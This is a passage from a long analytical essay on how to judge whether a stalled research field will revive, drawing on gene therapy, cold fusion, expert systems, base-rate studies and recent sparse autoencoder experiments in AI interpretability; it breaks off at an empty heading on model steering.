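In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with mild OTC deficiency, a liver disorder, died four days after receiving a gene carried by an adenovirus. The virus had set off an extreme immune reaction. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* notes that two monkeys had earlier died of similar liver damage. A few years later, doctors treating boys with SCID-X1, a severe immune deficiency, discovered that the gene therapy could cause leukaemia. It eventually did so in five of 20 patients, one of whom died. US regulators halted a group of related trials in January 2003. Lundstrom (2019), in *Gene Therapy Today and Tomorrow*, describes widespread scepticism, falling funding and drug companies withdrawing from the field.

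*DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*, a review written after these events, concluded that there had been little progress since 1990. But it also mentions that the first two boys to develop leukaemia had been treated successfully for their immune deficiency, SCID-X1. The disease usually kills untreated children in infancy, so this was a much stronger result than anything from the early 1990s. By 2003 the field had a treatment that worked but sometimes caused cancer, a different problem from having no treatment.

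The causes of harm were also becoming clear. In the boys with leukaemia, the virus had inserted the gene it carried next to one that can drive cancer. *A systematic review of immunosuppressive protocols used in AAV gene therapy* reports that Gelsinger had high levels of antibodies against the adenovirus before treatment, and that these made his reaction worse. To avoid these problems, researchers turned to adeno-associated virus (AAV), which usually provokes a milder reaction, and redesigned the viruses they used on blood cells.

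*Gene Therapy for Retinal Degenerative Diseases* describes an encouraging early result, the successful treatment of inherited retinal disease in mice in 1996. The eye is a good place to start because it is small, needs only a low dose and is partly protected from the immune system. In 2017, an AAV treatment for an inherited form of blindness became the first gene therapy for an inherited disease to win US approval.

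Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012, for a rare disorder of fat metabolism, but the maker withdrew it five years later after very few patients had received it. Approvals for haemophilia, sickle cell disease and several other conditions followed. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a severe disorder closely related to Gelsinger's, using a gene editor designed for his mutation. They delivered the instructions for the editor as mRNA in lipid nanoparticles, so the revivals of gene therapy and mRNA medicine partly overlap.

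The old danger remains. Also in 2025, two boys with muscular dystrophy died of liver failure after high doses of an AAV treatment, and US regulators restricted its use. In October 2026, Oliveira and colleagues reported that patients in early trials of an mRNA treatment for Gelsinger's disease had tolerated repeated doses well, and that a blood marker of the disease had returned to normal.

### Cold fusion

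In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed a current between two electrodes in heavy water, which contains deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen. One electrode was palladium, a metal that absorbs large amounts of hydrogen. Fleischmann and Pons said their cells gave off more heat than the current supplied, and far more than any chemical reaction could explain. If deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the palladium, the world would have a cheap and almost unlimited source of energy.

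Groups at Caltech, MIT and the British laboratory at Harwell soon tried the cold fusion experiment and found neither excess heat nor signs of fusion. Georgia Tech announced that it had detected neutrons, then withdrew the claim within days because its detector was sensitive to heat.

The original results were also inconsistent with known physics. When two deuterium nuclei (D) fuse, one of two reactions occurs, each about half the time:

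$$\mathrm{D + D \to {}^{3}He + n} \quad (3.27\ \text{MeV}) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{D + D \to T + p} \quad (4.03\ \text{MeV})$$

Two deuterium nuclei usually fuse in one of two ways, which are about equally likely. One produces helium-3 and a neutron, and the other produces tritium and a proton. Each fusion releases an average of 3.65 MeV, or about 0.6 trillionths of a joule, so one watt of heat requires about 1.7 trillion fusions a second, half of which would release a neutron. Fleischmann and Pons reported roughly 40,000 neutrons a second, about one 20-millionth of the number expected from one watt of heat. The neutrons from a working cell would have endangered everyone in the room. Supporters replied that some unknown reaction must be producing heat without neutrons.

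A US Department of Energy panel reported in November 1989 that the evidence for cold fusion was not persuasive. It opposed a special research programme but supported modest funding for careful experiments through the ordinary channels. A few laboratories still claimed excess heat, but none could produce it on demand for a sceptical visitor. The department commissioned a second review in 2004. Its reviewers split about evenly on whether there was excess heat, most found the evidence for nuclear reactions inconclusive, and the overall conclusions were much the same as in 1989.

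From 2015, Google spent about $10 million on a fresh test of cold fusion, something a stalled field seldom gets. Some 30 researchers at several institutions investigated whether scientists had dismissed the idea too early, and Curtis Berlinguette and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2019. One group tried to fill palladium with as much deuterium as supporters thought necessary, but could not make stable samples at the highest concentrations. A second fired pulses of deuterium ions at palladium to check an old report of tritium, and found none. A third heated metal powders in hydrogen and found no unexplained heat in 420 tests. The programme did produce better instruments and new knowledge about metals that absorb hydrogen.

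Because the samples are unstable, supporters of cold fusion can still say that nobody has tested the right conditions. In 2025 Berlinguette's group reported that loading palladium with extra deuterium raised the rate of fusion by about 15%. But the group was bombarding the metal with fast deuterium ions, which was already known to cause fusion. Their device used 15 watts and produced about a billionth of a watt.

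### Expert systems

Expert systems relied on rules such as "if the patient has these symptoms, suspect this infection". Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed experts, drafted rules from their answers and corrected them against test cases. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led the field, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions.

The best-known example, XCON, worked out which parts the computer maker DEC needed for each customer's order. Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that XCON began with 480 rules, and that DEC credited it and a related system with saving more than $40 million a year. Japan, the United States and several European governments funded large programmes in the field, and one veteran remembered about one new company appearing each week. At the height of the boom in 1984, the Yale professor Drew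 McDermott warned a conference panel that excessive expectations could end in disaster. In his worst case, much of which came true, the start-ups failed and researchers renamed their projects to hide the connection with AI.

XCON's rules were expensive to maintain. Elliot Soloway and colleagues reported in 1987 that the system had grown to about 6,200 rules, roughly half of which changed every year. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to look after its expert systems. If each cost $150,000 a year, the total was about $9 million, which DEC could easily afford out of savings of $40 million. A company a tenth of DEC's size would have saved perhaps $4 million, but if its products changed as often, it might have needed almost as many specialists. Most customers were closer to the smaller company's position, and the shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

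An observer around 1990 could therefore have known that the method worked, that it was profitable for at least one large company, and that few others could copy it. The remaining hope was that a system with enough general knowledge would learn the rest by itself. Doug Lenat began the Cyc project in the mid-1980s to test this idea, and estimated that entering the necessary knowledge would take 2,000 person-years. Cyc has since grown to about 30 million rules but has not become the self-teaching system he intended.

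The companies collapsed, but programmers went on writing rules. Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM describes how the same basic idea returned in the 1990s as "business logic" and how rules became central to network security. A bank's program that refuses a loan if the applicant's debt exceeds a set share of income works on the same principle. For routine decisions like this one, the fall of expert systems looks like a hype correction, since programmers kept using the method after interest in it faded. As a way to reproduce expert judgement in general, the method looks much closer to saturation.

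### Signs visible at the low point

People who look back on revivals often mention a reproducible effect, a named obstacle and some success under easier conditions. The table shows which of these signs appeared in the evidence available when each field was at or near its lowest point.

| | mRNA, about 2000 | Gene therapy, 2003 | Cold fusion, 1990 | Expert systems, about 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
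| Reproducible effect | Yes, in cells and animals | Yes, in boys with SCID-X1 | No | Yes, in daily use at DEC |
| Named obstacle | Immune reaction, instability, delivery | Immune reaction, cancer from misplaced genes | Too little deuterium in the metal | Cost of collecting and updating rules |
| Success under easier conditions | Rats and mice | Mouse eyes; blood cells treated outside the body | None that others could confirm | Narrow, well-defined tasks |

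Cold fusion differs from the other three fields most clearly in its lack of a reproducible effect. But reproducibility is little help in predicting how far an effect will extend. Expert systems had the most reproducible results of the four fields, because a program gives the same answer every time. Insisting strictly on reproducibility can also penalise a young field. The benefit of modified mRNA varied with the type of cell and the experiment, and one study found no benefit at all.

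All four fields had a named obstacle, so having one does not separate the fields that revived from those that did not. A better test is whether researchers could see the effect despite the obstacle. In the mRNA experiments, cells made the protein but inflammation limited how much, so partly reducing the inflammation should have increased production somewhat. Karikó's experiments found this kind of gradual improvement. An obstacle that explains why researchers saw no effect, as the shortage of deuterium did in cold fusion, is a poor reason to expect success.

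Both revived fields had succeeded under easier conditions, but so have many medical treatments that cure mice and then fail in people. Success with small sets of rules misled people badly about expert systems, because larger sets had problems that small ones barely showed. This was partly because rules can interfere with each other. A set of 480 rules has about 115,000 pairs that might conflict, while a set of 6,200 has about 19 million, so 13 times as many rules give 167 times as many pairs. Most pairs never interact, but someone who changes a rule has to know which ones do.

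Expert systems thus pass all three tests, so an observer who relied on those tests in 1990 would have expected a revival. One difference is that solutions in the medical fields could be reused more widely. A modified building block that calms the immune system can go into the mRNA for almost any protein, and a safer virus can carry many different genes. An insurance company could not use DEC's rules for assembling computers and had to start again with its own experts.

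An observer in 1990 could have seen this difference, but it was picked after the outcomes were known, from only four cases. It also needs refining. Relational databases, which Haigh compares with expert systems, also had to be set up separately for each company, yet they flourished. Ordinary staff could learn to run a database, while an expert system needed people who were scarce and expensive. The cost of each new use may therefore matter more than whether the solution can be copied exactly.

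### Why revivals are easier to find than dead fields

The two revived fields have attracted a Nobel Prize and many histories. Fields that never revived are seldom written about, unless they ended in scandal like cold fusion or cost as much as expert systems. One of these lesser-known fields is magnetic bubble memory, a way of storing computer data that Bell Laboratories invented in the 1960s and Intel and Texas Instruments sold around 1980. It worked reliably and had some specialised uses, and its drawbacks, price and speed, were obvious. But hard disks and memory chips improved faster, and most manufacturers soon gave up on it. Bubble memory showed all three signs, yet few people outside the industry remember it.

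An invented example shows how much historians can distort a reader's impression by writing mostly about fields that revived. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 stalled fields revive, and that 90 of those 100 and 540 of the other 900 had a named obstacle. Suppose also that historians write about 80% of the revived fields and 2% of the rest.

| | Revived, with a named obstacle | Did not revive, with a named obstacle | Share of these that revived |
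|---|---|---|---|
| All stalled fields | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| Fields with a written history | 72 | 11 | 87% |

A stalled field with a named obstacle has about a one in seven chance of reviving, though someone who learned about such fields from histories would think revival was almost guaranteed.

Histories can still help show how much a sign should change an estimate. In the example, 90% of revived fields and 60% of the others had a named obstacle, so the sign is 1.5 times as common among revivals. This ratio stays the same however few dead fields historians describe, provided they choose them at random, but they tend to choose notorious ones. If only 30% of the dead fields in the histories had a named obstacle, the sign would seem three times as common among revivals, and readers would trust it too much.

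Hindsight also makes the obstacles look clearer than they were. The Nobel Assembly emphasises inflammation and low protein production, the problems that its prizewinners solved. When Karikó and Weissman published their discovery, Penn Medicine's announcement, *Penn Study Finds a New Role for RNA in Human Immune Response* (2005), suggested uses in cancer and genetic disease but didn't mention vaccines. Karikó's persistence has become part of the story too, but other researchers were surely just as persistent with ideas that never worked, and nobody has had much reason to interview them. A fairer sample would have to start from a list of fields that somebody drew up before knowing which would recover.

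## Counts across many technologies and research fields

Since the 1990s, the consultancy Gartner has placed dozens of new technologies on its hype cycle each year, and anyone can look up what became of those on an old chart. Other researchers have counted improvements in products, citations to old papers and the yield of research budgets. These counts include failures that historians would have ignored. But none of them covers research fields that stalled and then revived, so a funder has to work out how far each result applies to such fields.

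### Recovery after a fall in hype

Gartner's hype cycle has five phases. In the *innovation trigger*, a breakthrough or a product launch attracts attention. Expectations then rise beyond what the technology can do, until they reach the *peak of inflated expectations*. Products disappoint, investors turn away, and the technology enters the *trough of disillusionment*. On the *slope of enlightenment*, the remaining users learn what it is good for. On the *plateau of productivity*, the technology is in wide use, so "plateau" here means a high level of adoption rather than a pause in results.

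The hype cycle makes disappointment look like a stage on the way to success. According to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), technologists in Silicon Valley used it to answer doubts about the profits from AI. Some older technologies did follow the curve. Investors in British railways, for example, lost their money in a crash, but the companies used the capital to build a national network.

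The investor Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's hype cycle charts in an article reprinted in Machine Learning Times as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of the more than 200 technologies on the charts, about 50 appeared for only one year, and only a handful passed through the phases roughly in order. His firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "not that well".

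The Economist extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and its own calculations. It estimated that about a fifth of technologies go through the whole cycle, from excitement through despondency to widespread use. Of those that fall into the trough, six in ten do not rise again. Together, these estimates imply that about 50 of every 100 technologies enter the trough and about 20 of those recover. The other 50 either succeed without a slump, as cloud computing and solar power did, or fade away before reaching one.

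The closest figure to a base rate in these studies is a 40% chance of recovery, but the data behind it are subjective. Gartner's analysts decide where each technology belongs on the hype cycle, and Datamatics' *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* reproduces Gartner's notice that its publications are opinions, not statements of fact. The Economist quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick calling the charts "vibe-based data".

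Gartner's analysts also sometimes move a technology backward. They had cloud AI services on the slope of enlightenment in 2023, then returned them to the trough a year later. Campus Technology's *Cloud AI Services Slide Back to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024) quotes their explanation that many new services based on generative AI had come to market and users had had trouble with them. The label had stayed the same while the products under it changed. A study that ended in 2023 would have counted cloud AI services as a recovery, while one that ended in 2024 would have counted them as still in the trough. The end date also affects the count for every technology that entered the trough recently, since some of the six in ten may simply need more time.

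The charts are also the wrong measure of whether a research field is exhausted, because Gartner says they represent the maturity and adoption of technologies. Companies can fail to buy the good results of a research method, or sell a lot of a product that researchers stopped improving years ago. Expert systems would count as a failure on such a chart, although programmers went on using the systems' rules under another name.

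### Long waits between improvements

Measurements of product performance come closer to research results. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, Sood and Tellis (2005) traced the performance of 14 technologies in computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. They found long flat stretches broken by jumps, rather than a single S-curve for each technology. This means a manager who mistook the first flat stretch for the top of the curve would have given up too early.

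In *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2010) widened their earlier sample to 36 technologies in seven markets. They included every technology they could identify in each market, to avoid picking cases that suited a theory. The gas-discharge lamp, which makes light by passing a current through a gas, stagnated for many years and lost its lead to the arc-discharge lamp, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, gas-discharge lamps improved substantially and took the lead again. A comparison of the two in year 15 would have given good but misleading evidence that gas-discharge technology was exhausted.

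The step-and-wait model of 2012, which treats progress as irregular steps with waits between them, estimates how long these flat stretches typically last. Sood and colleagues fitted it to 804 yearly observations of 25 technologies in six markets. For each technology they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, such as the light a lamp gives per watt, and counted any improvement as a step. The table shows some of the model's predicted average waits and steps, with the steps converted from logarithms.

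| Technology | Average wait | Average improvement per step |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic storage | 1.3 years | 42% |
| Inkjet printing | 2.2 years | 148% |
| LCD monitors | 3.3 years | 65% |
| Optical storage | 10.8 years | 260% |
| Gas-discharge lamps | 14.0 years | 31% |
| Incandescent lamps | 19.7 years | 12% |

The median of the 25 waits is about 4.5 years. If the chance of an improvement is the same every year, a technology with that average wait has a 64% chance of going two years without one, a 33% chance of going five years and an 11% chance of going ten. Two flat years are more likely than not even when nothing is wrong. Magnetic storage has much shorter waits, so its chance of two flat years is only 20% and its chance of five is about 2%. A long period without improvement is therefore much stronger evidence of trouble in a technology that used to improve every year than in one that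 has always improved slowly.

How long a technology goes without improving is a poor guide to how much it will then improve. Optical storage and incandescent lamps both had gaps of over a decade between improvements, but optical storage then more than tripled its capacity, while incandescent lamps gained 12%. Across the whole sample, technologies with longer gaps tended to make somewhat smaller improvements. When more technologies competed in a market, each made smaller improvements after longer gaps, possibly because they were dividing the same money and researchers.

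To test the model, Sood and colleagues hid the last five years of each technology's record and tried to predict them. They ran the same test on several rival models, first using only past performance and then adding information such as the technology's age and the number of competitors. The table gives the median errors, again converted from logarithms.

| Forecasting method | Past performance only | With added information |
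|---|---|---|
| Step and wait | 22% | 14% |
| No change at all | 27% | not applicable |
| Logistic curve | 31% | 36% |
| Exponential growth | 57% | 35% |

The step-and-wait model did best on this measure and had the lowest error, alone or tied, for 10 of the 25 technologies. The most useful comparison is with the second row, a forecast of no improvement for five years, which beat both the logistic curve and exponential growth, whether or not those models had the added information. On another measure, which divides each error by the level of performance, the no-improvement forecast also did 6% to 7% better than the step-and-wait model with its added information.

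This success is of little use to a funder, because a forecast of no change can never predict a revival. The forecast scores well because the typical technology improved only modestly in the test years, averaging 27% above its starting level. The step-and-wait model has a similar weakness. LED lamps were improving rapidly in the test years, and every method in the comparison, including step and wait, was typically wrong about them by a factor of three or more. The methods were most accurate for technologies that hardly changed, which are the ones for which a funder least needs a forecast.

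The sample also contains only technologies that reached the market, so it has no record of steps for those that nobody managed to sell. Every wait, by definition, ends in a step. A funder can therefore use the waiting times to judge how long a technology may stall before it improves again, but not how likely a given stalled technology is to improve again.

### Papers ignored for decades

Scientific papers offer far larger samples. Bibliometricians, who study science through its publications, call a paper a "sleeping beauty" if other researchers ignore it for years and then suddenly start citing it. Several teams have tried to count sleeping beauties.

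van Raan and Winnink (2019), in *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research*, searched the citation histories of about 7.2 million medical papers. They looked for papers that had averaged at most one citation a year over their first five years and then at least five a year over the next five. Among papers published between 1980 and 2007, 5,247 passed this test. About 4.28 million others had an equally quiet start but did not take off. The chance that a little-cited paper woke up at that point was therefore

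$$\frac{5{,}247}{5{,}247 + 4{,}281{,}407} \approx 0.12\%$$

or about one in 800. Longer sleeps ended in an awakening much less often. Of the papers published from 1998 to 2002, 1,568 woke after five years and 194 after ten, a drop by a factor of eight. The number of papers still asleep hardly shrinks in between, so the chance of waking must have fallen by about as much. The drop was less steep for papers from the early 1980s, when 291 woke after five years and 75 after ten.

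These rates depend heavily on the definition. In an earlier study with other thresholds, van Raan found sleeping beauties at a rate of about 0.01% of all papers published in a year, according to Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided thresholds altogether. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, and measured how far the real record fell below the line:

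$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}$$

Here *cₜ* is the number of citations in year *t*, *ℓₜ* is the height of the line in that year, and *tₘ* is the year with the most citations. If a paper has no citations until year 4 and then receives 10, the line passes through 2.5, 5 and 7.5 in the years between, and *B* is 15. If the 10 citations come in year 20 instead, *B* is 95. A paper whose citations rise steadily from the start has a *B* of zero.

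Ke and colleagues calculated *B* for 22 million papers from all the sciences. The scores formed a continuous range, with fewer and fewer papers at higher scores and no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Mildly delayed recognition is therefore common, and extreme delays are very rare. Delayed recognition is also more common than chance would produce. When they shuffled the citations among physics papers while keeping the order of publication, the highest score was 30, while one real physics paper scored 1,722.

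About 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to points, which introduced a standard method for simplifying large sets of data, drew few citations until 2002. A 1958 recipe for making graphite oxide began to be cited heavily in 2007, when researchers wanted it for work on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Both ideas were sound from the start, and their citations rose because demand for them grew.

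Practical use can also revive interest in neglected papers. Pesquisa FAPESP reports van Raan's finding that 16% of the sleeping beauties in physics woke when patents mentioned them. In medicine, van Raan and Winnink found that a growing share of sleeping beauties had a patent citation before other scientists noticed them. A funder who looks only at academic citations might miss the first sign of a revival.

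Easier searching may also have contributed. Of the 15 highest-scoring papers in the study by Ke and colleagues, 13 began to attract many citations between 1994 and 2007, when scientific literature moved online. But the measure favours papers that went many years with few citations, and the data end in 2011, so papers with late rises in citations would dominate the list even if searching had not become easier.

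Van Raan and Winnink also noticed that citations to their sleeping beauties increased slightly, on average, before the sudden rise. This may be an early sign of an awakening, but the average covers only papers that did awaken, so it doesn't show how many of the other four million papers had the same small increase but did not awaken.

The one-in-800 figure would be far too low as a base rate for the revival of a stalled field. Most little-cited papers never raised any expectations, and many deserve their obscurity. A stalled field has usually produced something that impressed people, or they would not be disappointed. The figure also measures attention rather than correctness, since a long-ignored paper can become widely cited and still turn out to be wrong, and a correct result may never be noticed.

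### Falling returns in fields that keep advancing

Measures of attention and results both leave out research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares progress with research effort for computer chips, crops, medicine and the American economy as a whole. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of results divided by the effective number of researchers, which it estimates by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker.

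Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. This is a growth rate of about 35% a year (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by two), and it stayed roughly constant from 1971 to 2014. Over the same 43 years the effective number of researchers rose by a factor of 18. If we set the number in 1971 at 1, productivity was

$$\frac{0.35}{1} = 0.35 \ \text{ in 1971} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.35}{18} \approx 0.019 \ \text{ in 2014}$$

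An 18-fold fall in research productivity over 43 years averages nearly 7% a year (the natural logarithm of 18, about 2.89, divided by 43), so productivity halved about every ten years. By this measure, returns to chip research fell sharply during one of the most successful runs in the history of technology. A funder who left the field when returns had fallen by half would have left in the early 1980s.

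Returns to research also fell in the other cases. Research on corn and soybean seeds grew more than twentyfold between 1969 and 2009 by the narrowest measure, while yields kept rising at about the same pace. For new drugs, the number of approvals per unit of research fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered, leaving a total decline by a factor of 5 by 2014. Years of life saved per cancer research publication rose until about the mid-1980s, then fell. Even long declines in returns can therefore reverse, although an observer in 2007 would have had no reason to expect this from the figures.

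Whether chip research became less productive depends on how we measure productivity. Bloom and colleagues measure how many researchers it takes to sustain a constant percentage growth rate, because standard theories of economic growth assume that this number stays constant. This is a demanding test for a single field, since each doubling has to add as much as all earlier progress combined. After 43 years of doubling every two years, a chip holds about 3 million times as many transistors. If we instead count transistors added per researcher, productivity rose by a factor of about 165,000.

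The economist Thomas Philippon argued in *Additive Growth* (2022) that the productivity of whole economies grows by constant amounts, not constant percentages. If he is right, we should expect the percentage return on research to fall even when research is as productive as ever. But corn seed research became less productive by either measure. Corn yields roughly doubled over the forty years, rising by about the same number of bushels each year, while the amount of research grew twentyfold. The gain per researcher therefore fell by a factor of about 20 in bushels and about 40 in percentage terms.

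The best measure for a funder is the one that matches how the results will be used. A hospital values each additional patient treated about equally, so it should count absolute gains. An engineer whose programs need ten times the computing power for each noticeable improvement should count percentage gains. Neither measure can show saturation, which would require the gains themselves to shrink toward zero no matter how many people worked on them.

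### Crowding

Large fields may also slow down because nobody has time to notice new ideas. *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, and compared years when a subject published few papers with years when it published many.

As subjects grew, citations became concentrated on papers that were already famous. When electrical and electronic engineering had about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year they received 16.7%, and the less-cited half's share had fallen from about 44% to just over 20%. The most-cited papers also changed less from year to year. Chu and Evans compared each year's ranking of a subject's 50 most-cited papers with the next year's, using a correlation that is 0 if the two rankings are unrelated and 1 if they are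 identical. The correlation was about 0.25 in a subject with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000.

Their explanation is that readers become overloaded. Someone who can read 200 papers a year can cover a fifth of what is published in the small subject but only 0.2% in the large one. Readers then rely on papers that everyone knows, and reviewers find it easier to accept work that builds on them. A new idea has to catch on almost at once, because it can't gain readers gradually when thousands of other papers are published every week.

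From outside, such a field would look saturated, because effort would be rising while the leading ideas were the same as ten years before. But a field that had found its best ideas would produce the same stable rankings, so citations alone aren't enough to tell the two apart. Some authors may also cite famous papers out of habit while working with newer ideas.

A funder could test which explanation is right by paying for trials of neglected proposals. Most of these would fail in a saturated field, but in a crowded one some would work even though few people had read about them. Choosing the proposals partly at random would keep the field's established researchers from picking only those that resembled their own work.

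Crowding is unlikely to explain a stall in a very small field. Sparse autoencoders and related work have an estimated 50 to 100 full-time researchers, who produce few enough papers for all of them to follow. Crowding in the larger field around them could still cause a stall if people who might have supplied a missing tool never hear about the work.

### A base rate for a young research method

A funder looking for a starting probability could choose between numbers that differ by a factor of more than 300:

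| Study | Result | Main reason it may not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| The Economist | About 40% of technologies recover from the trough | Counts adoption, from Gartner's opinions |
| van Raan and Winnink | About 0.12% of little-cited papers take off after five years | Most of the papers never raised expectations |
| Sood and colleagues | Median wait of about 4.5 years between improvements | Covers only technologies that reached the market |

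The 40% figure is the most relevant, because Gartner's technologies had also excited people and then disappointed them. It is probably too high for a young research method. Companies already sell most of the technologies on a Gartner chart, and having customers gives them a strong reason to keep improving their products. A young method may depend on a few grants and can disappear when they end. On the other hand, a method only has to be useful to other researchers to count as a success, while a technology on Gartner's chart needs a mass market.

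These considerations don't yield a precise base rate for revival. A range of 10% to 40% seems defensible as a starting point, though it is not a measurement. The range is still useful when both ends lead to the same decision. Keeping a team of five for ten years takes 50 person-years, so the head start it would provide in a revival has to be worth more than 500 person-years if the chance of revival is 10%, but only 125 if it is 40%. A funder who values the head start at 1,000 person-years can go ahead, and one who values it at 50 can decline. The choice depends on the base rate only when that value is between 125 and 500.

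Evidence about the method itself should then change the estimate. Suppose a young method passes two independent tests, and methods with a future pass each test three times as often as those without one. An initial 10% chance that the method has a future then rises to 50%, and an initial 40% chance rises to 86%.

A better base rate would be fairly easy to collect. Someone could take the programmes of a few large conferences from 15 years ago, list every method with at least 20 papers, and keep those whose share of papers later fell by half. Specialists could then judge which of these methods had since beaten a strong baseline on a practical task, preferably without knowing the purpose of the count. A hundred methods would be enough to tell a 10% revival rate from a 40% one.

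## Experiments on sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have tested one young method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), more thoroughly than most. Enthusiasm grew in 2023 with papers such as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). In small models, researchers found features that responded to DNA sequences and legal language. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, another team applied it to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. Templeton and colleagues also found that the SAEs' training loss fell roughly as a power law, so each doubling of computing power cut it by about the same percentage. The method seemed likely to keep improving with scale.

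### The training objective

The loss is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. In the standard version it has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

Here *x* is the list of activations, *x̂* is the version rebuilt from the dictionary, and *fᵢ(x)* is the strength of entry *i*, which is never negative. The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the activations and their rebuilt values. The second part is the sparsity penalty, and *λ* sets its weight. Training averages the loss over millions of activations.

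Suppose a model has only two units, with activations of 3 and 4. A dictionary with one entry per unit rebuilds them exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7*λ*. A single entry pointing in the direction (0.6, 0.8) also rebuilds them exactly, with a strength of 5 and a penalty of 5*λ*. If the two units stood for separate concepts that nearly always occurred together, training would still favour the merged entry, so a low loss doesn't show that the entries match the model's own concepts.

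Newer designs limit the number of active entries directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps the *k* strongest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero, while BatchTopK keeps an average of *k* per token across a batch. JumpReLU gives each entry its own threshold. Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

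### Detecting harmful requests

Smith and colleagues tested classifiers on harmful requests because they thought a good dictionary ought to help with this task. A linear probe uses every activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. They expected a classifier based on a few meaningful dictionary entries to avoid this and cope better with unfamiliar data. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 requests, used 1,014 for validation, and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with new disguises. Some of the test requests looked harmful but were harmless, or the reverse.

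The score was the chance that a classifier ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. Classifiers based on a single SAE entry scored lower, although the best came close. With five or more entries, the SAE classifiers were nearly perfect on familiar requests, but their scores dropped more than the probe's on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

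The team also trained linear probes on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals. This lowered the score by about 0.002 on familiar test requests and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction had lost information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar data. The SAEs had been trained on general text, and the team suspected that they should also have been trained on real conversations. Further training on conversations reduced the drop on unfamiliar requests to 0.039 and improved the SAE classifiers, but they still did worse than the probe. The mismatch in training data therefore explained at most part of the method's poor performance.

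The SAEs were more useful for finding flaws in the dataset. One entry separated harmful from harmless requests very well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected this and similar flaws before the final comparison, so the linear probe could not learn them either. The final scores therefore did not reflect the SAEs' help in finding the flaws, although Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws with simpler methods at about the same time.

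This result makes a pure hype correction somewhat less likely, because a sound method would have had a fair chance of matching the probe. It does little to distinguish saturation from a missing tool or a benchmark mismatch. The probe scored 0.999, so an SAE had almost no room to do better, as with the digit tests of 1998. Smith and colleagues also became unsure whether even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe on this task. This was only one of several results behind their decision to change course.

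### A wider range of data

Because a single task might have suited SAEs badly, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether one sentence followed from another. They compared SAE classifiers with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe.

The researchers chose methods as someone would have to in practice, before seeing the test results. For each task, they picked the ordinary method that did best on validation data and recorded its test score. Then they added SAE classifiers to the options and repeated the choice. This avoids the common mistake of trying many dictionaries on the test data and reporting the one that happened to score best. Where wrong labels or a change in the kind of text would have made the validation data misleading, they compared one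 SAE classifier directly with logistic regression.

| Condition | What the researchers changed | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Chosen in 14 of 113 tasks; average score fell slightly |
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced data | Between 5% and 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Mislabelled data | Up to half of the labels flipped | No average gain |
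| Shifted data | Eight tasks with translated or altered test examples | Worse than logistic regression on average |

SAEs performed best on some datasets, and a paper that described only those would have looked encouraging. Averaging across every task avoids that selective reporting.

Some of the trouble with shifted data came from irrelevant entries. In a task that required spotting the phrase "living room" in an English sentence, one of the eight entries most useful in training responded to living rooms, but another responded to materials used in scientific experiments. The researchers asked a language model to rank the entries by relevance and kept only the most relevant, which raised the score on shifted data by 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on another. An ordinary probe can't be pruned this way because it has no readable parts.

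The study weakens one version of the benchmark-mismatch explanation, that SAEs would do better than probes if the conditions were hard enough. It doesn't test another version, that SAEs might be useful for finding properties nobody has thought of, because every task involved a property that somebody had already named and labelled. It also used existing dictionaries, so it provides little evidence about what a better training method could achieve.

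### Steering a model

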